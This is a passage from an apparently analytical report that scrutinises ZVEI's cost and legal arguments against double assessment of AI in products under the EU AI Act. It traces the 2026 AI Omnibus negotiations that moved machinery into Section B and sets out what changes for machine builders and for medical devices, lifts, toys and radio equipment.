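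The €6,200 is a rough figure because Renda and colleagues assumed the savings, and they write elsewhere that the actual savings are unknown. Prices have probably risen since they assumed €400 an hour for a notified body's review, as the certification company BSI (2025) lists €545 for additional hours in its AI Act fees. Renda and colleagues also found that notified bodies for medical devices seldom examine individual software products, so some companies may have to use the more expensive route through a quality system.

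The estimate excludes duplicate work inside the company, such as reconciling two risk assessments. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what this work costs, but it may well be more than the notified body's fees. Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, cites industry figures that put its members' fees at less than 10% of the cost of complying with medical-device law, though it has an interest in presenting them as low. Most of the €319,000 pays for quality management, security and documentation, and much of that cost would remain if the EU moved the same AI requirements into product law.

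ZVEI also gives a lower range of €23,850 to €40,400 for companies that can reuse existing systems, such as risk management. It attributes this range to "the Commission" without naming a document. The figures may come from a Commission answer to a parliamentary question, which ZVEI links to in the same paper. The range is similar to the costs per product in the table, so it is plausible and probably more relevant to ZVEI's members than €319,000. But it is also a total for additional costs, and ZVEI does not say how much of it is duplication.

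### The €600,000 and the €30 billion

In its May 2026 press release *AI omnibus*, DIGITALEUROPE claimed that moving machinery out of Section A saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. It cited a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association. A month earlier, it had attributed almost the same figure to Commission methodology, notably the 2021 study.

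In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE's director general Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) breaks the amount down into €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These are the costs of complying with the AI Act as a whole, and the breakdown does not show that they duplicate costs under product law. She also puts the cost in later years at up to €150,000, which is hard to reconcile with €300,000 for annual operations.

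ZVEI gives no source for its estimate that the current system would cost €30 billion over five years. The figure probably comes from DIGITALEUROPE, which gives €31 billion for the same period and mentions 2.2 million manufacturers, but does not publish its calculation. At €600,000 in the first year and €150,000 in each of the next four, a company would pay €1.2 million, so €31 billion would be the total for about 26,000 companies.

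Other estimates are much lower. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the cost of the entire AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years. Renda and colleagues estimated €1.5 billion for the EU in 2025 for all high-risk AI, not just AI in products. They assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, so their total could also be far off. But the €30 billion figure is not evidence of the cost of double assessment unless someone publishes the calculation behind it.

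Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a manufacturer that developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, because animals kept triggering its safety light barriers at night and stopping production. It abandoned the project after assessing the AI Act's requirements. She does not name the company, and one of the burdens she lists, the data protection impact assessment, comes from data protection law. The example still shows that expected costs can stop a useful project before anyone pays for an assessment. But there is good reason to examine such a camera carefully, because someone could be badly hurt if it mistook a crouching worker for an animal.

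### ZVEI's member survey

ZVEI's own evidence is the member survey in which 85% of companies saw no gain in competitiveness and 65% were unsure how to implement the AI Act. Its June 2025 paper also reports that only 30% agreed that the AI Act increases legal certainty. ZVEI did not publish the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and the results concern the AI Act as a whole, not double assessment or its cost.

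In the same paper, ZVEI says the biggest obstacles to AI in its industry are unclear economic benefit, missing data or fear of data misuse, and a shortage of skilled staff. It does not count regulation among them, though it adds that heavy regulation in Germany makes failed AI projects very expensive.

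## Moving the AI requirements into product law: the proposal, the objections and the 2026 amendment

ZVEI's fourth claim is that the AI requirements belong in product law. The EU accepted much of this for machinery in 2026, but by then ZVEI had changed its request several times.

### How ZVEI's demand changed

In its June 2023 position paper, *AI-Act*, ZVEI still supported regulating AI in principle and welcomed the AI Act's close link to the NLF. It asked for changes within that design, including a narrower definition of AI and at least 36 months to prepare. It also wanted a product to count as high-risk only if the AI directly affects the safety-relevant parts that make an outside assessment necessary. The EU came close to granting this last request in 2026 with Article 6(1c).

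By June 2025 the AI Act was in force, and ZVEI wanted all Section A products exempted from it, with AI requirements in product law only where needed. As an alternative, ZVEI suggested moving all Section A laws into Section B, which became known as the merger.

An exemption removes the AI Act's requirements unless somebody shows that a product law needs them, whereas under a merger, AI in these products can still be high-risk, and the EU is supposed to build the requirements into each product law. ZVEI did not always distinguish between the two. In *The EU's Apply AI Strategy Must Address the Issue of Double Regulation*, ZVEI's managing director Sarah Bäumchen simply said that industrial AI "should be excluded from the AI Act".

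In April 2026 ZVEI argued for the merger, calling it a technical change that would not deregulate anything. It wrote that the high-risk classification and the relevant duties would remain, and that manufacturers would meet those duties through product law. According to ZVEI, 48 industry associations supported this position.

### "Already covered" and "nothing is lost"

This promise is hard to reconcile with ZVEI's first claim. If product law already covers the risks of AI, the EU has no reason to copy the AI Act's requirements into it. Copying all of them would also leave manufacturers with roughly as many AI requirements as before, in a different law.

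The 2025 demand avoids the problem because ZVEI asked to add only necessary requirements that were missing. But anyone who thinks product law is nearly complete would add very little. ZVEI could also defend its 2026 position by saying that product law covers some of the risks, the merger keeps the remaining requirements, and the EU would write any duty found in both laws only once. This position is sensible, but it concedes that product law alone was not sufficient.

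A merger that keeps every requirement also saves only the cost of the overlap, not the €319,000 that ZVEI cites.

SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* reports that members of the European Parliament argued that AI Act obligations can be less stringent for products that sectoral laws already regulate. So Parliament, whose version of the merger ZVEI supported, did not describe the merger as neutral either.

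### Objections to the merger

The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws, opposed the merger. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, set out the reasons in *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an internal Council paper of 17 April. ZVEI answers similar objections in its April paper without naming the critics.

**Weaker protection.** The presidency warned that medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery would be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. ZVEI calls such criticism a misunderstanding, since the requirements would continue to exist. The disagreement is about timing, because the requirements take effect only once the Commission has written them into product law. The presidency was right to worry about moving them there without deadlines. ZVEI says the approach already works for vehicles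 and aviation, which Section B covers, but in July 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force, the European Union still wrote that Section B laws would incorporate the requirements "in due course".

ZVEI replies to the objection about a legal gap that the existing system also causes delays, because standards are missing and there are too few notified bodies. It adds that the Commission can write the rules faster through delegated acts, which supplement or amend parts of a law, than the EU can pass new laws. Delegated acts are faster, but the Commission can adopt them only where a law gives it the power, and a full merger would have needed a suitable power for each of the product laws. Missing standards are also a better reason for postponing the AI rules than for moving them.

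The presidency expected inconsistent supervision and less legal certainty if each sector had its own AI rules. ZVEI answers that the two-track system is itself fragmented, and that many national authorities already share market surveillance and may interpret the rules differently. This is a fair description of enforcement, but under the AI Act those authorities would at least be interpreting one text. Moving the requirements into product law could also leave suppliers worse off. A company that sells the same person-detection model for robot arms, lifts and toys might have to meet three slightly different sets of AI requirements instead of one.

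One could argue that Section B was never meant for NLF products, because most of its laws, such as those on cars and aircraft, work differently from the NLF. ZVEI replies that Section B already contains one NLF law, on marine equipment. This shows that the arrangement is legally possible, but it is weak evidence of how well Section B would work for machine builders. The marine equipment law is unusual in that its technical requirements come from international shipping agreements and a notified body always takes part in the assessment. Most machine builders work from general EU requirements and assess their own products.

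The presidency instead proposed keeping Section A and removing overlaps one at a time, through guidelines, a narrower definition of a safety component, and a power for the Commission to lift individual AI Act requirements where product law already had equivalent ones. It argued that this would avoid duplication with less disruption. The argument is convincing for a law with only a few overlaps, but manufacturers would have to wait for the Commission to find them.

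### The negotiation

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 without changing the two lists. In December it separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B. The Council's negotiating mandate of 13 March 2026 did not move machinery or any other product law. It asked the Commission for guidelines on duplication with product law. The presidency's April paper, which compares the three institutions' texts, leaves the Council's column empty where Parliament's text moves the laws.

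Parliament voted for the full merger on 26 March as part of a wider package. MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) gives the result as 569 votes to 45. Negotiations with the Council began the same day.

On 1 April the presidency found no support among member states for the full merger. In its paper of 17 April it still asked them how far they would go, and listed four options. Option A was its own compromise package. Option B added work on joint standards, and Option C added a clarification of which risks count under the machinery and radio equipment laws. Option D combined that clarification with moving some laws to Section B, "for example the Machinery Regulation".

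The member states at first rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, as Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April. The German government wanted looser rules, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, to free industrial AI from restrictive regulation. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, he argued that sectoral rules already covered many products, which is also ZVEI's first claim. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) noted, however, that he had diverged from his coalition partner.

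VDMA, the German association of machine builders, was becoming doubtful for a different reason. It wanted machinery in Section B, but complained that the negotiators were adding complicated new provisions. If they could not agree to simplify the rules substantially, VDMA preferred to keep the original ones, because a "halfway solution" might cause more confusion than it was worth. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), an entry in the lobby register, shows that VDMA set out this position in a paper it sent to members of the German parliament on 22 April. VDMA represents the companies the move was meant to help, so its warning deserves some weight.

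The next round began on 28 April and failed after 12 hours, as Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported. IAPP, citing an MLex journalist, attributes the failure to Parliament's insistence on the merger. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said companies that had prepared for the AI Act now faced chaos. Without a deal, some of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August.

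On 5 May, in *Industrial AI in the AI Omnibus* (2026), ZVEI favoured Parliament's approach but asked for "at the very least" Option D. Two days later, the negotiators agreed on something close to Option D, with machinery as the only law to move, which gave ZVEI its minimum but not the full merger.

Other industry associations welcomed the machinery change but were disappointed with the rest of the deal. DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a major win for manufacturers but a missed opportunity for medical technology. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, said the deal avoided duplicate testing and documentation but fell short of what was possible. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the machinery change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) as an amendment that came at short notice and long remained contentious.

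Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, much less support than in March. But the same vote covered a ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and later dates for the high-risk rules, so it does not show what members thought about machinery. The Council adopted the law on 29 June.

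### What changed for machinery

With the Machinery Regulation in Section B, Article 2(2) applies only a few provisions of the AI Act to high-risk AI in machinery. The table shows how this affects the main provisions.

| AI Act provision | Subject | Position for machinery after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Which AI in products is high-risk | Applies directly |
| Articles 8 to 15 | Requirements for the AI system, such as data quality and human oversight | The Commission must reflect the relevant requirements in machinery law |
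| Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents | The Commission must reflect the relevant requirements in machinery law |
| Article 26 | Duties of organisations that use the AI | Does not apply, and the Commission has no duty to carry it over |
| Articles 57 to 59 | Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under supervision | Apply only once machinery law contains the AI requirements |
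| Article 60a | Testing in real-world conditions | Applies, but each member state decides whether to allow such tests |
| Articles 102 to 112 | Amendments to other laws, transitional rules and review | Apply directly |

The new Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add the AI requirements to Annex III, the list of safety requirements for machines. These acts must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's rules for high-risk products start to apply. If the Commission meets this deadline, it will avoid the legal gap that critics feared.

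The timetable is tight. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and can extend that period by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to finish by about the end of March 2028. The law guarantees manufacturers no minimum time to prepare, although ZVEI had asked for 24 months after the publication of standards. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not apply as a fallback. Machine builders would then be subject only to the AI rules already in the Machinery Regulation.

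The content of the delegated acts could also cause disputes. Annex III covers the design and construction of machines, whereas quality management and incident reporting are company duties. The Commission may add only "health and safety requirements", but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The Commission can clearly require the maker of the warehouse arm to check whether the detection model overlooks people in wheelchairs, because they could be injured. It is less clear whether it could require a check for discrimination that endangers nobody.

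ZVEI's promise that the relevant duties remain is not quite accurate for companies that use the machines. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the warehouse operator would have had to assign competent people to oversee the detection model and inform workers before using it. These duties no longer apply to high-risk AI under the machinery rules. Occupational safety law already requires employers to inform workers about dangerous equipment, so the practical loss may be small.

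### The robot arm after the amendment

The arm whose model keeps adjusting after installation is still high-risk, because the model prevents injuries and the arm needs a notified body. Its manufacturer will follow one law and one procedure. The notified body will need designation only under the Machinery Regulation, which should ease the shortage that ZVEI complained about. By August 2028 the notified body will also have to check the new AI requirements in Annex III, presumably including one on training data.

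Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, Article 20(10) allows manufacturers to use those written for the AI Act. A manufacturer that follows them gains a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements in Annex III. In the meantime, a supplier can therefore use the same standards for a robot arm and a lift.

A supplier that sells a camera with a frozen model as a separate protective device may not be able to self-assess it using general AI standards, because self-assessment under Part B of the machinery list depends on standards specific to the product category. If authorities read this condition strictly, the supplier would need a notified body. ZVEI had predicted in April that the merger would make self-assessment possible again, but for such products this depends on standards that still have to be written.

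Machine builders may also lose an exemption for existing designs. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an AI system without meeting the high-risk rules if it sold the first unit before those rules applied and has not significantly changed the design. The exemption does not cover the new machinery requirements, because they will be part of another law, which applies to each machine when it first goes on sale. Unless the Commission adds a transitional rule, an unchanged robot arm might have to meet the new requirements, while the manufacturer of an unchanged lift could still rely on Article 111.

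### Why this is not a full exemption

Some reports make the change sound larger than it is. AI systems under the Machinery Regulation were never automatically high-risk, though Table.Media wrote after the deal that they would no longer be. The two conditions in Article 6(1) still determine which AI in machines is high-risk. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* correctly reports that machinery need only comply with sectoral safety rules, with safeguards, but those rules will include AI requirements taken from the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* more precisely describes machinery as exempt from the Act's "direct applicability".

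The limit in Article 2(2) also applies only to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). A warehouse might use a second model on the arm's camera to rate its workers' speed. The AI Act classifies AI for evaluating workers as high-risk because of its use, whatever product contains it, so from 2 December 2027 the provider of that model must meet the Act's requirements directly.

### Products that stay in Section A

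For medical devices, radio equipment, lifts and toys, the EU chose a version of the presidency's alternative. Under the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the Commission can limit individual requirements for high-risk AI in these products if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement in question. The limitation must also not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

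The final version is stronger than the presidency's draft of April 2026. The draft covered only Articles 9 to 15 and allowed the Commission to adopt rules but set no deadline. The enacted text adds Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management and the duties of importers and distributors. It requires the Commission to adopt the rules by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Council's press statement and its *Timeline* both still refer to implementing acts, the instrument in the April draft.

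Article 2(13) requires the Commission to test ZVEI's first claim one requirement at a time. The claim is more likely to hold for risk management for medical devices, which already has its own harmonised standard, than for the rules on training data. Radio equipment manufacturers will probably gain little, because radio equipment law contains few requirements specific to AI. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on how to combine risk management, quality management and documentation under both laws.

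If the Commission misses its deadline for machinery, machine builders will temporarily have fewer AI requirements to meet. But if it has not acted under Article 2(13) by August 2028, makers of medical devices will have to meet the AI Act's requirements in full, including any that their own product law already covers.
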